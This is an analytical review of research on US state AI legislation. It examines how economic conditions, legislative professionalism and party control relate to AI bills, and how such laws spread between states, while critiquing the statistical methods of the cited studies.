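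The state-level models can't test this explanation because they treat all AI laws alike. Delaware adopted a measure in 2019 directing state agencies to plan for job losses from AI and minimize them. Utah's 2020 law set up a partnership to develop the technology. If legislators fear seeming indifferent to jobs, high unemployment should hurt a bill like Utah's but help one like Delaware's. A model that estimated the effect of unemployment separately for the two kinds of bill could test this, but with only 27 laws it would have very little data.

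A simpler explanation is the pandemic, which led many legislatures to suspend or shorten their sessions in 2020, when unemployment peaked. Legislators had less time for subjects that weren't urgent, which usually included AI. The adoption models include a linear trend over the years, which can't account for an unusual year like 2020, so some of the pandemic's effect on legislatures probably shows up as an effect of unemployment. The researchers also note that the predicted effect fades once unemployment passes about 6 percent, but this adds little evidence because a logistic curve has to flatten as the probability nears zero.

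### Six values of inflation

The inflation result has the smallest p-values of the economic findings but is the least trustworthy. The inflation rate is national, so every state has the same value in a given year, and the six years from 2017 to 2022 supply at most six different values. The first model's 266 rows repeat those values. Clustering the standard errors by state does not account for events that affect all states in the same year, so the inflation estimate looks far more precise than it is.

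Inflation also rose over roughly the same years as interest in AI. In the model for first laws, each passing year multiplies the odds of adoption by about 19, while each point of inflation divides them by about 12. When two features move together, large and opposite weights often mean that the model has split a few yearly changes between them more or less arbitrarily. Anything else that lowered the number of AI laws recorded in 2021 or 2022 would look like an effect of inflation. For example, the NCSL list from August 2022 may leave out some laws from the year when inflation was highest.

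A stricter model would use a separate indicator for each year instead of a straight-line trend. Inflation would then drop out because it is the same for every state in a given year. The unemployment coefficient would come only from comparing states within the same year, such as high- and low-unemployment states in 2020. The published adoption models do not include this check.

In the simplest model covering all AI roll calls, each extra percentage point of unemployment multiplies the odds that a legislator votes yes by about 1.4, and higher inflation also goes with more yes votes. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators see the value of AI bills in hard times but put off adopting them until conditions improve. Alternatively, leaders may hold votes only on the bills most likely to pass when the economy is weak, which would raise the share of yes votes without any legislator becoming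 more supportive of AI laws. But the link with unemployment almost disappears once the model accounts for differences between states and between bills.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) nevertheless cites the economic finding as evidence that unemployment and inflation explain adoption better than unified party control does. Parinandi was more cautious in the Niskanen Center interview, calling the study behind that finding "already dated" because its data end in 2022.

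### Wealth, age and education

Two Brookings studies, both using qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), cover the much busier period that followed. In the first, *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined which states introduce many AI bills by comparing 385 bills with each state's age structure, income per person, poverty, governor's party and voting record.

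States tended to have many AI bills if they combined a younger population with a Democratic-leaning electorate, or high income with a Democratic governor. California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington had both combinations. Nevada and Virginia had only the first, and Connecticut and Massachusetts had only the second. States tended to have few bills if they had a Republican-leaning electorate, or an older population combined with either lower incomes or a Republican governor.

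Denford and colleagues suggest that younger voters understand technology better, that richer states can afford to design and run regulation, and that older populations slow legislation down. These explanations are guesses, because the study did not measure voters' knowledge of technology or the cost of running an AI law, and states with younger populations differ from the rest in many ways besides age.

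The article also gives inconsistent dates for its bills, with January 2023 to October 2025 in the introduction but only the 2025 sessions in the methods section. The shorter period is probably right, because the total is almost the same as the 386 bills in the second study, which covers 2025. Virginia is listed with a Republican governor in the results for transparency bills but a Democratic one in the results for governance bills. Since QCA sorts only 50 cases, a few errors like this could change which combinations emerge.

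A bigger problem is that the article does not mention adjusting for how many bills a state introduces on all subjects. Suppose legislators in one state file 10,000 bills, 60 of them on AI, and legislators in another file 1,000, 10 of them on AI. The first state has six times as many AI bills, but they make up 0.6 percent of its total, compared with 1 percent in the second. New York's legislators file an unusually large number of bills on almost everything, which may explain its place among the leaders better than its wealth, its age or its interest in AI.

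Researchers now have the data to make this adjustment. *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (Langehennig and Roney, 2026) searched about 1.45 million state bills and identified 3,124 on AI, or roughly one in 460. One in four of the AI bills was purely procedural, creating a task force, study or report. Separating those out matters too, because a state with 40 study bills has done less than one with 40 regulatory bills.

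Estimates of the passage rate for all state bills differ widely. *How Predictable is Your State?* (2018), which used bill texts and other information to predict which bills reach the floor, reports that over 30 percent of all state bills become law, while MultiState estimates under 15 percent. If the higher figure is right, AI bills pass much less often than other bills, rather than at about the same rate. The two sources may differ in what they count as bills, such as whether they include resolutions, so AI bills are better compared with other bills from the same state and dataset.

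### More failures in richer states

The second Brookings study, which sorted bills into three themes, examines passage rather than introduction. Denford and colleagues found that richer states and better-educated ones had more failed AI bills and higher failure rates. States with strong business conditions or less poverty had fewer failures. A weak business environment was the condition most strongly associated with bills not passing, followed by a workforce with little advanced training.

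The figures on failure are shaky because the tracker apparently missed many failed bills. A workforce with little advanced training is also among the conditions for bills *not failing*, so in these states the study mainly identified bills without a recorded outcome.

"Better-educated" is also a loose description, because the study's index of human capital combines schooling with patents, business incubators and high-tech jobs. A high score can reflect a large technology industry as much as a well-educated public.

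Denford and colleagues offer explanations that go well beyond these measurements. They propose that educated states write more ambitious and technical bills, which then attract more opposition, but they did not score bills for ambition or complexity. They credit strong business communities with supplying experts who improve drafts and reduce conflict, but they also suggest that powerful technology companies persuade legislators in rich Democratic-leaning states to stall bills. Either could be true in particular states, but together they use the presence of business to explain both why bills pass and why they fail. Distinguishing between them would require evidence on who testified, who lobbied and how the bills changed.

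### Staff, salaries and session length

Legislators with full-time pay and expert staff should find it easier to write laws on a technical subject. *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* (Langehennig 2025) compares 43 states' rankings on the Squire index of legislative professionalism with the number of AI bills in their 2023–24 sessions. Highly professional legislatures such as those of California, New York and Massachusetts had many AI bills, while North Dakota, Kentucky and Idaho had one each. There were large exceptions, such as Virginia, which ranked 33rd for professionalism but 5th for AI bills, and Texas, which ranked 24th and 7th. The bill counts are not adjusted for a state's size or its total legislative output.

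Parinandi and colleagues find no clear association between legislative professionalism and either the introduction or adoption of AI legislation, but this does not rule out a real effect. Their estimate for first laws is consistent with a 0.1-point increase in the professionalism index doing anything from cutting the odds by about two-fifths to more than tripling them. In the supplement, AI bills advance less far in more professional legislatures, though the evidence is weak (p<0.10).

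Two newer studies found that economic and institutional factors predict AI laws. *Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026), a Penn State study focused on AI security, uses a dyadic model and concludes that economic capacity and institutional professionalism drive adoption. *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* (Kim 2025), a Georgia Tech doctoral dissertation, analyzed more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025. It found that bills were more likely to pass in states with greater institutional capacity, but less likely to pass in states with larger economies and higher levels of education. Kim suggests this is because such states have more interest groups to satisfy and more rigid procedures.

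The results on economic size conflict less than they seem to, because Parinandi and colleagues studied whether a *state* passes an AI law, while Kim studied whether a *bill* passes. For example, a large state might have 100 AI bills, each with an 8 percent chance of passing, and a small state might have 10, each with a 15 percent chance. If the bills pass or fail independently, the large state is almost certain to pass at least one, while the small state has about an 80 percent chance. The large state can also expect 8 laws, compared with 1.5 for the small state. Economic size would then have a positive weight in a study of states and a negative one in a study of bills, and both results could be correct.

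Kim's result on education also agrees with the Brookings finding on failure rates, but the two are not fully independent. Both include bills from 2025, and a few wealthy states with very large numbers of bills could strongly influence both. For example, New York's companion bills lower its passage rate, which could look like an effect of education or income. Counting each pair of companion bills once would reduce this problem.

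The results on professionalism are harder to reconcile, since Parinandi and colleagues and the Penn State researchers both studied adoption by states. The effect in the newer study may have been too small to detect before 2023, when few states had AI laws. That study's economic and institutional measures may also overlap, because the most professional legislatures are mostly in states with large economies.

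The states that passed the most AI laws do not have the most professional legislatures. Preliminary results in UC Davis's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* cover 1,116 AI bills from 2020 to 2025, of which 175 became law. New York, New Jersey and California introduced the most bills, but Texas, Maryland and Georgia, which all have part-time legislatures, passed the most, with 43 laws between them. The Texas legislature normally meets for only 140 days every two years. Short sessions may force legislators to decide quickly, whereas many of the bills in New York, New Jersey and California were still pending.

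The UC Davis ranking needs checking before anyone relies on it, because it leaves California out of the top ten even though the state's governor signed more than a dozen AI bills in September 2024 alone. The researchers removed nearly 400 of the roughly 1,500 bills on the NCSL list as unrelated to AI, and different exclusion criteria might move California up.

*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) also found little connection between states' fiscal and infrastructure resources and the priorities in their advice to schools. States issue this guidance outside the legislature, which is much easier than passing a law, so legislative staff and session time could still matter for bills.

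### Technology jobs and data centers

Economic conditions may affect AI legislation differently now than they did from 2017 to 2022. Few voters had used a chatbot then, and few bills dealt with jobs that AI had already changed. High unemployment might now increase support for some AI laws, such as California's limits on automated firing. In the Niskanen Center interview, Parinandi expected lawmakers to pay more attention to job losses as AI reaches professional work, because professionals have more money and political influence than the factory workers whom earlier automation displaced.

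Kim's dissertation comes closest to an up-to-date test. Bills were more likely to pass in states with more technology employment, but less likely to pass in states with larger economies and higher levels of education. The result for technology employment fits the Brookings finding that bills were less likely to pass in states with weak business environments. This correlation does not show whether technology workers and companies push for AI laws, help legislators write milder ones, or are just located in states where such laws pass for other reasons. Technology employment also covers far more than AI, so a state with many software contractors could have the same level as a state with a leading AI developer, although their legislators would hear quite different demands.

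Data centers are a newer and more visible sign of the industry, and Brennen found that state laws shifted toward data centers, child safety and consumer protection in 2026. No published study appears to have tested whether a state's data centers predict its AI laws. They could lead to more regulation, since residents may press for limits on power use, or to less, since governors compete for the investment. Parinandi gave the example of Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's governor, who has talked about leaving PJM, a wholesale electricity market shared by several states, to gain more control over the electricity supply for data centers.

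Denford and colleagues plan to repeat their analysis with the results of the 2026 sessions. Researchers who add data centers as a predictor in a study like this would need to decide whether to count laws about data centers as AI laws. States with many data centers have more reason to pass such laws, so if a tracker includes them, data centers will predict AI laws almost by definition. Brennen counts data-center laws separately, which avoids this problem and would let researchers test whether the industry's presence also affects bills on chatbots, employment or insurance.

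## Does party control decide which AI bills pass?

Party control affects what kind of AI law a state passes more than whether it passes one. In 2025, 46 states enacted at least one AI law, so both Democratic-run and Republican-run states passed them. Democrats introduce more AI bills, including most of those that would put heavy duties on companies. The parties' votes have differed modestly on consumer-protection bills and not clearly on other AI bills, but the only statistical study of those votes covers them only through 2022.

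Party can matter at one of these points but not another. A party might file most of the bills without passing more laws than the other party, or it might pass more laws even though its members vote much like their opponents.

### Who introduces AI bills

Dawson and colleagues counted 260 AI measures introduced in 2025 through June 27. Democrats introduced 173 and Republicans 84, although Republicans hold more seats. If Democrats still held about 45 percent of seats and Republicans about 54 percent, as in late 2021, Democrats introduced about five AI measures per 100 legislators and Republicans about two. New York's mostly Democratic legislators, who file unusually many bills of every kind, account for some of the gap.

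Only three of the 260 count as bipartisan, which probably understates how often the parties work together. Brennen found that 32 percent of the AI laws of 2025 had sponsors from both parties, but only 11 percent did when he counted primary sponsors alone. The Brookings figure is probably also based on primary sponsors alone.

Parinandi and colleagues found no clear link between unified Democratic control and the introduction of AI bills from 2017 to 2022, but they did find that states that had voted for Donald Trump were less likely to introduce them. These results are hard to interpret separately, because a state that votes heavily for Trump rarely has a Democratic governor and two Democratic chambers. The model also includes the governor's party and the legislature's average ideology. Because all four variables measure much the same thing, an association they share can easily show up in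 the estimate for only one of them.

### Which states enact them

In the same study, unified Democratic control was positively associated with passing an AI law, but only at p<0.10. The governor's party, the legislature's ideology and the state's vote for Trump had no clear association. This is weak evidence for a Democratic advantage. The model includes about fifteen features, and one or two would be expected to reach that threshold by chance.

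A more recent count shows almost no advantage for either party. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 219 AI bills signed into law in 2025, and 136 of them (62 percent) came from states that Trump won in 2024. Trump won 31 of the 50 states, also 62 percent, so both groups averaged about 4.4 laws per state. The count dates from September, before California's governor had finished signing bills, so a full-year figure would probably favor Democratic-voting states slightly. It also uses a broad definition of AI laws, since MultiState found only 145 in the whole year.

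A state's presidential vote is only a rough guide to which party controls its government. Brennen's mid-2026 figures use party control itself. By July 1, about 61 percent of states under unified Republican control had enacted an AI law that year, compared with 69 percent of those under unified Democratic control. If he used the usual totals of 23 Republican and 16 Democratic states, those percentages represent 14 and 11 states. But three of the Republican states (Montana, North Dakota and Texas) held no regular session in 2026. Without them, the Republican figure is 14 of 20, or 70 percent. California's new laws in September raised the Democratic figure to at least 75 percent, but a difference of one state is too small to mean anything.

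States with divided government may be less likely to pass AI bills. Brennen counted 29 states with new AI laws, and only four of them were among the 11 states where neither party had full control. One of the 11, Nevada, did not meet, so the rate is 4 in 10. Divided control gives each party a chance to block the other. In Virginia in 2025, for example, a Republican governor vetoed a broad AI bill from a Democratic legislature. Denford and colleagues suggest that Republican legislators may also stall a Democratic governor's AI bills to deny the governor a victory. However, ten states is a small sample, and some divided states, such as Pennsylvania and Michigan, have legislatures that meet for most of the year and could still pass AI bills.

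### How legislators vote

In the 32 roll calls that Parinandi and colleagues analyzed, a Democrat had an estimated 99.8 percent chance of voting for a consumer-protection bill, compared with 84 percent for a Republican. Across all AI bills, the gap was only about 5 percentage points.

Conservative legislators were also less likely to support consumer-protection bills, even after controlling for party. The estimated chance of a yes vote fell by about 20 points from the most liberal legislators to the most conservative. Members of a committee that had handled the bill were more likely to vote for it. Votes on other AI bills, which mostly promote economic development, showed no clear pattern by party or ideology. Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to support those bills, though one might expect them to be if they simply preferred helping the industry to regulating it.

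The party gap on consumer protection remained when the researchers clustered the standard errors by bill. Still, it would rarely decide a final vote, because most Republicans supported the consumer-protection bills that reached the floor. In a chamber of 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans, the estimates imply about 93 or 94 yes votes.

Bills that reach a floor vote are not a fair sample of the ones introduced, because leaders choose which bills get a vote. Suppose a Republican-run chamber receives ten consumer-protection bills, and Republicans support two and oppose eight. Leaders schedule only those two for a vote, and both pass almost unanimously. The roll calls then show nearly every Republican voting yes, although the party opposed eight of the ten bills.

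The same problem affects the figure for Democrats. Most of the states that proposed AI bills in these years were on the coasts, including California, New Jersey, New York and Washington, where Democrats ran the legislature for most or all of the period. Democratic leaders there had little reason to call votes on bills that divided their own members, so near-unanimous Democratic support partly reflects their choice of bills, a choice Republicans in those chambers did not have. Some of the 16-point gap may therefore be a difference between majority and minority parties, and the gap could shrink or reverse in a Republican-run chamber. More votes from Republican-run chambers would help separate the two explanations. Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature unanimously passed a 2019 law that opened pretrial risk-assessment software to public inspection, but one law is not enough evidence to choose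 between them.

### What legislators said they wanted

Surveys avoid part of this problem, because legislators can give opinions on ideas that never reach a vote. In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states responded, a rate of about 2 percent. In most questions, respondents chose between general positions on AI, such as regulating it now or waiting.

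Sixty-five percent said it was better to start regulating now, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties also gave similar answers on AI's social and ethical risks, but they disagreed about how far government should go. The last five rows of the table give the share who said the risks of a particular use outweigh its benefits.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
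| Social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support data-privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: predictive policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automating labor | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: product, news and social media recommendations | 53% | 48% |
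| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

Although the parties split over formal regulation, about nine in ten Republican respondents wanted some government oversight of AI. That includes the 53 percent who wanted the government to monitor AI and offer incentives without formally regulating it. Only 8 percent wanted companies to regulate themselves. The largest party gaps were over policing and weapons, where the parties already disagreed on many issues unrelated to AI.

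The sample is small and may not be typical. It included roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the 29-point gap between the parties on formal regulation has a margin of error of about 17 points. Republicans made up 65 percent of respondents but 54 percent of all legislators, and no one responded from California or Texas, two of the states most active on AI. Staff could answer for their legislators. People interested in AI were probably more likely to reply, which could inflate the share who wanted to regulate it soon.

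General support also did not guarantee support for particular bills. Forty-five percent of respondents said they would support requiring companies to do risk assessments for some AI products, with no significant difference by party. Yet all the comprehensive bills, which usually include such assessments, failed in 2025. Legislators can support assessments in general and still object to a bill's rules on who must do them, what they must cover and the penalties for not complying.

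### How Illinois's hiring bills divided the parties

Jacobson and colleagues combined the survey with case studies of how legislators debated particular bills. They started with 19 AI measures enacted between 2019 and 2022 and looked for those that imposed new rules, since these seemed most likely to divide the parties. They chose four cases (one in Idaho, one in Illinois and two in Colorado) and studied the hearings, testimony and votes. The votes ranged from unanimous in Idaho to party-line on a Colorado insurance bill.

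The researchers looked for four things that could make legislators fall back on party loyalties: how supporters defined the problem, what the bill required, who testified, and which existing policy area it touched. A bill on police software, for example, might provoke familiar arguments about crime, but supporters could present the same software as part of a wider problem with government technology. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for choosing the policy area where a proposal is likely to meet the least resistance.

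Illinois's HB 2557 of 2019 passed with support from both parties. It required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review interview videos. On the House floor, the Democratic sponsor presented notification as an uncontroversial step. Representative Davidsmeyer, a Republican, confirmed that the bill mainly required employers to tell applicants and then called it a good "personal protection bill."

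Two years later, HB 53 added a requirement to report applicants' race and ethnicity to a state agency. It applied to employers that rely solely on AI to decide who gets an in-person interview, and the reports had to cover who applied, who got interviews and who was hired. The bill had no fee, certification or enforcement provision. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water", but some legislators thought even this would burden small businesses too much. The bill passed, though a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

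The racial reporting duty seems to have opened a slight party divide, with only a small group of Republicans opposing the bill. The comparison can't show whether they objected to reporting itself or to its focus on race, because the second bill changed both the requirement, from notifying applicants to reporting data, and the problem, from privacy to racial bias. A bill that required employers to report something unrelated to race would help separate the two. The national protests over racial justice in 2020 also came between the two bills and may have affected the votes.

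The first bill's easy passage may also have hidden a disagreement. Some Republicans may have supported notification because it accepted the use of AI in hiring and imposed little cost, while some Democrats may have seen it as a first step toward stronger rules. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, warned that notification alone might do little about discrimination while giving employers cover to use AI. Jacobson and colleagues call the agreement on the bill a "pseudo-consensus" that might not last once legislators considered stricter rules.

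All four cases ended in laws, so they can't show how often party conflict stops a bill. The study would have left out any proposal that Republican committee chairs refused to hear.

### What Republican states have passed

Parinandi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Republican states, apart from a few such as Idaho, were not especially likely to pass consumer-protection laws on AI. Several have since done so. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2025 Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation* listed 16 laws from the first part of 2025 that could affect private companies. Republicans sponsored 11, Democrats sponsored four, and one was part of New York's budget. The list came out before California's governor signed that year's main AI bills, so it overstates the Republican share for the full year.

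Four of the 11 Republican-sponsored laws are from Texas and two are from Utah. Texas's SB 1188 requires health care practitioners to tell patients when they use AI and to check the information it produces before adding it to a patient's record. Texas's HB 149 forbids AI systems that encourage self-harm or crime and creates a program for testing AI under a regulator's supervision. Utah's SB 226 requires businesses to disclose when they use generative AI in some high-risk dealings with consumers. These laws protect consumers, although the Future of Privacy Forum found that Republican-led bills often focus on government use of AI or on shielding companies from liability. Democratic-led bills more often focus on transparency and consumer protection.

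The parties also tend to prefer different kinds of rules. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *More Than 1000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*, Texas legislators introduced 19 bills on child safety and biometrics (including deepfakes) and passed five. Those laws mostly set criminal penalties for specific harms. Democratic-leaning coastal states were more likely to pursue general rules on how organizations manage AI, which usually require ongoing work from companies. Dawson and colleagues also traced most of the sweeping bills to Democrats in states such as California, New York and New Jersey.

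This difference between the states has exceptions. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a report for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, reviewed 276 AI laws from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 specifically regulated companies or others that develop or use AI. These came from 12 states, a few of them Republican. Republican states have also restricted their own governments. Montana in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws requiring a warrant for some government uses of facial recognition or biometric surveillance data. By contrast, only California, New York and Illinois have frontier-safety laws, and all three are under unified Democratic control.

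Counting the states that have a law doesn't always show whether party control matters. By mid-2026, for example, 48 states had a law on sexual deepfakes, so party control can't explain which states have one. It might still explain which states acted first or how severe their penalties are.

### Is AI policy becoming more partisan?

Jacobson and colleagues argue that the early agreement on AI is weakening as lobbyists organize and proposals become more demanding. Langehennig also describes the subject as increasingly partisan. The main statistical evidence comes from Parinandi and colleagues, who gave each roll call a party unity score. Despite its name, the score measures how differently the two parties vote:

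score = | (D_yes − D_no) − (R_yes − R_no) | / 2

D_yes is the share of Democrats who voted yes, and the other terms work the same way. If 98 percent of Democrats and 84 percent of Republicans vote yes, the Democratic margin is 0.96, the Republican margin is 0.68, and the score is 0.14. A score of 0 means the parties split in the same proportions, and 1 means all Democrats voted one way and all Republicans voted the other.

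The published formula differs slightly because it drops the minus sign from any negative margin before subtracting one margin from the other. A perfect party-line vote would score 0, the same as a unanimous one. This looks like a typographical error, and the two versions give the same score whenever majorities of both parties vote the same way. But if the researchers used the printed formula, their scores would miss the votes that divided the parties most.

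Early AI votes divided the parties less than votes on other subjects did, but by the last year of the data, AI votes were the more divisive. A regression that compared votes within the same state also found that party division grew faster on AI than on other subjects. But the data include only 32 AI roll calls over four years, or about eight a year, so a single party-line vote could raise a year's average division score by around 0.12. The regression also has a row for each legislator's vote, even though everyone in a roll call shares one score, so it has far less information about AI than the number of rows suggests. Parinandi and colleagues offer no strong explanation for the growth and do not claim to have found its cause.

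Votes on AI bills could have become more partisan because the kind of bill changed. Jacobson and colleagues list eight AI measures enacted in 2019. Only two imposed new rules, while most of the others set up studies or encouraged the industry. Both measures they list for 2022 imposed rules. This shift toward regulation would have made votes more partisan even if legislators' views of each kind of bill had stayed the same. Following similar bills over several years would better test whether those views changed.

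The evidence since 2022 is mixed. In *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) found "deepening partisanship" across 345 technology laws. Democratic and Republican legislators chose different subjects and took different approaches to the subjects they shared. The researchers expected the divide to grow in 2026, but Brennen's review of the first half of that year found both parties passing laws on more of the same AI subjects, including chatbots, mental health, professional licensing and sexual deepfakes.

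The parties weren't sponsoring more laws together, though. The share of AI laws with sponsors from both parties was 32 percent in 2025 and 31 percent in the first half of 2026, and the share with primary sponsors from both parties fell from 11 to 7 percent. Republican and Democratic states were mostly passing similar laws separately, which a party can do without the other's help when it controls the whole state government.

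Chatbot laws are the clearest example of AI legislation spreading quickly beyond the Democratic states that started it. California and New York, both Democratic, passed companion-chatbot laws in 2025. Brennen counted laws on companion chatbots or similar products from the first half of 2026 in eight states under unified Republican control and six under unified Democratic control. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) includes only four Republican-led states: Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska. It also lists six Democratic states that acted in 2026, so the two counts probably differ over which laws in Republican states qualify.

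Some of the wider agreement exists because the most divisive proposals have failed or been narrowed. In the Niskanen Center interview, Parinandi said Democrats were growing more hesitant to regulate an industry they wanted to attract. The Colorado Senate's 34–1 vote in 2026, for example, was for a rewrite that replaced stricter duties, so it is little evidence of whether Republicans had come to accept those duties. No published study appears to have repeated the roll-call analysis with votes after 2022, and the wide margins on a few well-known bills can't show whether the average vote has become more or less partisan.

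Democrats and Republicans can still unite over concern about technology, though for different reasons. In a February 2026 public radio report, WBHM's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states*, the political scientist David Primo said big tech had "scrambled the typical ideological alignments." The parties' chatbot bills share many basic safeguards, but Brennen found that Republican-backed ones were more likely to add strong age checks and parental oversight. New York and California also require age checks, so this difference doesn't always follow party lines.

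## Do states copy AI laws from one another?

States borrow definitions and individual provisions from one another's AI laws, but they rarely enact another state's law whole. Study findings conflict on whether a state is more likely to pass an AI law after its neighbors have. The most organized attempt to spread one approach began in 2023, when legislators from many states started working together on comprehensive bills. Only Colorado enacted such a bill with most of its duties on companies intact, and the state replaced that law before it took effect.

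### Four ways a policy can spread

Policy diffusion happens when one government's policy choice affects the choices of others. Much of the research on it began with Jack Walker's 1969 study of why some states adopt new programs sooner than others. In 1990, Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry introduced event history analysis to the field with a study of state lotteries.

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes four ways that policies spread between governments, including learning and imitation. In learning, officials look at how a policy worked elsewhere and how voters and interest groups reacted to it. For example, a legislator might check how New York's chatbot law is working before drafting a bill. Imitation means copying another government in order to resemble it, whatever the policy's results, as when a small state follows California to be seen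 as a leader on technology.

Economic competition can speed up or slow down adoption. A legislator may drop a strict requirement because they fear startups will move to Texas, or back a testing program because a neighboring state has one. The last mechanism, coercion, is pressure from a higher level of government. For example, states raised their drinking ages under the threat of losing federal highway money. Congress can also override state laws.

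Shipan and Volden tested all four mechanisms on antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000, with a separate measure for each. They measured learning by how widely other cities in the state had adopted the rule, and imitation by whether the nearest larger city had adopted it. They found evidence of all four. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the others, and large cities learned more and imitated less than small ones.

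AI laws are harder to study this way, partly because there are only 50 states. The measure of learning also makes sense only for a policy that turns out well. Wide adoption was a reasonable sign that smoking rules had succeeded, because few cities repealed them and health research supported them. Most AI laws are too new for anyone to know whether they work.

### Influence or a common cause?

Neighboring states can pass similar laws without influencing each other. Suppose ten coastal states each have a 40 percent chance of passing a chatbot law in any year, and ten inland states each have a 10 percent chance, regardless of what other states do. After one year, about four coastal states and one inland state have a law. Most of the remaining coastal states now border a state with a law, while most of the remaining inland states do not. In the second year, the remaining coastal states are still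 four times as likely to pass a law. A model that doesn't account for why coastal states are more likely to pass these laws would show a strong neighbor effect, even though no state influenced another.

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, studied 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. When they added measures of voters' policy views and of migration between states, the estimated effect of geographic and demographic closeness fell by nearly half. Bordering states are also not always the most alike. Bricker and LaCombe, in *The Ties that Bind Us*, describe the similarity of bordering states as a largely untested assumption and instead measure similarity with a survey of how citizens perceive other states.

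Several kinds of evidence could help separate influence from a common cause:

- **Timing.** If the laws a state's neighbors will pass *next* year predict its adoption as well as the laws they passed last year, a shared cause is the likelier explanation.
- **Text.** An unusual definition or a drafting error that appears in two bills is strong evidence of copying, although both sponsors may have taken it from a third source, such as the template that the software company Workday gave to legislators.
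- **Contact.** Testimony, emails and membership lists can show that a sponsor knew about the earlier bill. Researchers could also compare legislators who joined a multistate group with similar ones who didn't, but those who join are probably more interested in AI to begin with.
- **Borders.** Competition should matter most where people or businesses can easily cross into the next state. Berry and Baybeck used this idea in 2005 to separate competition from learning in the spread of lotteries.

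The number of states with a law is, by itself, weak evidence that they copied one another. Gilardi (2016) distinguishes diffusion, which is a process, from convergence, which is the degree to which states' policies become more alike. The 48 states with laws on sexual deepfakes have converged, but they could have copied each other or responded separately to the same apps and complaints from victims.

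### Conflicting results on neighbors

Parinandi and colleagues tested two kinds of neighbor. A geographic neighbor shares a border with the state, and an ideological neighbor is close to it in political outlook. For each kind, the model includes a variable for whether such a state had adopted an AI law by the previous year. The table shows the published coefficients as odds multipliers, with approximate 95 percent confidence intervals.

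| Outcome, 2017–2022 | A bordering state has an AI law | An ideological neighbor has an AI law |
|---|---|---|
| First AI law | 2.4 (0.4 to 15) | 0.14 (0.01 to 1.6) |
| Any AI law | 0.8 (0.2 to 3.5) | 0.5 (0.1 to 2.4) |
| Introducing a bill | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.1) | 1.3 (0.4 to 3.7) |

None of these estimates is statistically significant, but the ranges are so wide that they provide little evidence either way. A bordering state's law could cut the odds that a state passes its first law by more than half or multiply them by 15.

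*Regulating AI in State Governments*, a Penn State study, found that geographic proximity did not drive adoption. But UC Davis researchers report in preliminary results that neighbors' enactments significantly predict a state's own, which they call a "keeping up with the Jones effect."

The period may explain part of the disagreement. Parinandi and colleagues had 27 laws, while the UC Davis data, which run from 2020 to 2025, have 175. A moderate neighbor effect could easily be too small to detect with 27 laws but clear with 175. But AI laws also became more common almost everywhere after 2022. A state's neighbors were passing more of them in 2025 than in 2020, and the state itself probably was too, so a model needs to control for the national trend to estimate the neighbors' effect. The UC Davis article doesn't describe its controls or define a neighbor.

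At least 40 states had passed an AI law by 2025, so almost every state on the mainland bordered one that had. A yes-or-no measure of whether a neighbor has passed any AI law, like the one Parinandi and colleagues used, would then barely differ between states. Researchers would have to count neighbors' laws or look at one subject at a time. Looking at one subject would be better in any case, because when any AI law counts, a New Jersey study of economic growth looks like a response to Delaware's plan for job losses, although the two have little in common.

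The Penn State study concerns AI security in state government, where competition between neighbors is probably weak, because a rule on how an agency protects its data gives businesses little reason to move. The study models pairs of states, which tests whether states copy nearby states more than distant ones. If Maryland's legislators copy constantly but borrow equally from Virginia and California, distance will have no effect in the model. A null result for proximity therefore doesn't rule out copying.

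Distance has become less important for other policies too. DellaVigna and Kim found that from the 1950s to the 1990s, a state was most likely to adopt a policy if nearby states had it. Since 2000, the strongest predictor has been adoption by states under the same party's control. That link hardly weakened when they accounted for voters' views. They also found that in the last two decades, moving from divided to unified government made a state more likely to pass laws associated with the governing party but had no effect on bipartisan ones.

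The same pattern, with Democratic states mostly copying each other, doesn't fit chatbot laws or comprehensive AI bills well. Republican states such as Georgia and Idaho followed California and New York on chatbot laws within about a year, and comprehensive bills failed in most Democratic states.

### How much text do states share?

Studies that compare the wording of bills come closer to measuring copying. Kim found that most close matches were between bills from the same state, where sponsors had refiled an old bill or several legislators had filed duplicates in one session. Bills from different states often used similar language, but direct reuse was limited. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference paper that appears to use the same data, reports that copying between states is rare and mostly involves definitions.

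Other sources describe more borrowing. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, and CNTR, a Brown University research center, analyzed 1,804 state and federal bills and concluded that proposals often borrow and refine one another's language (ACLU and CNTR, 2026). *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that can't do what their makers promise, says that states have copied other states' technology bills with few changes, which gives early bills extra influence.

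These findings can be reconciled. If two 5,000-word bills share only a 200-word definition, just 4 percent of their text matches, even though that definition can decide which companies the laws cover. An average over hundreds of bills can also hide a small group of near copies, and text comparison misses ideas that a drafter has reworded.

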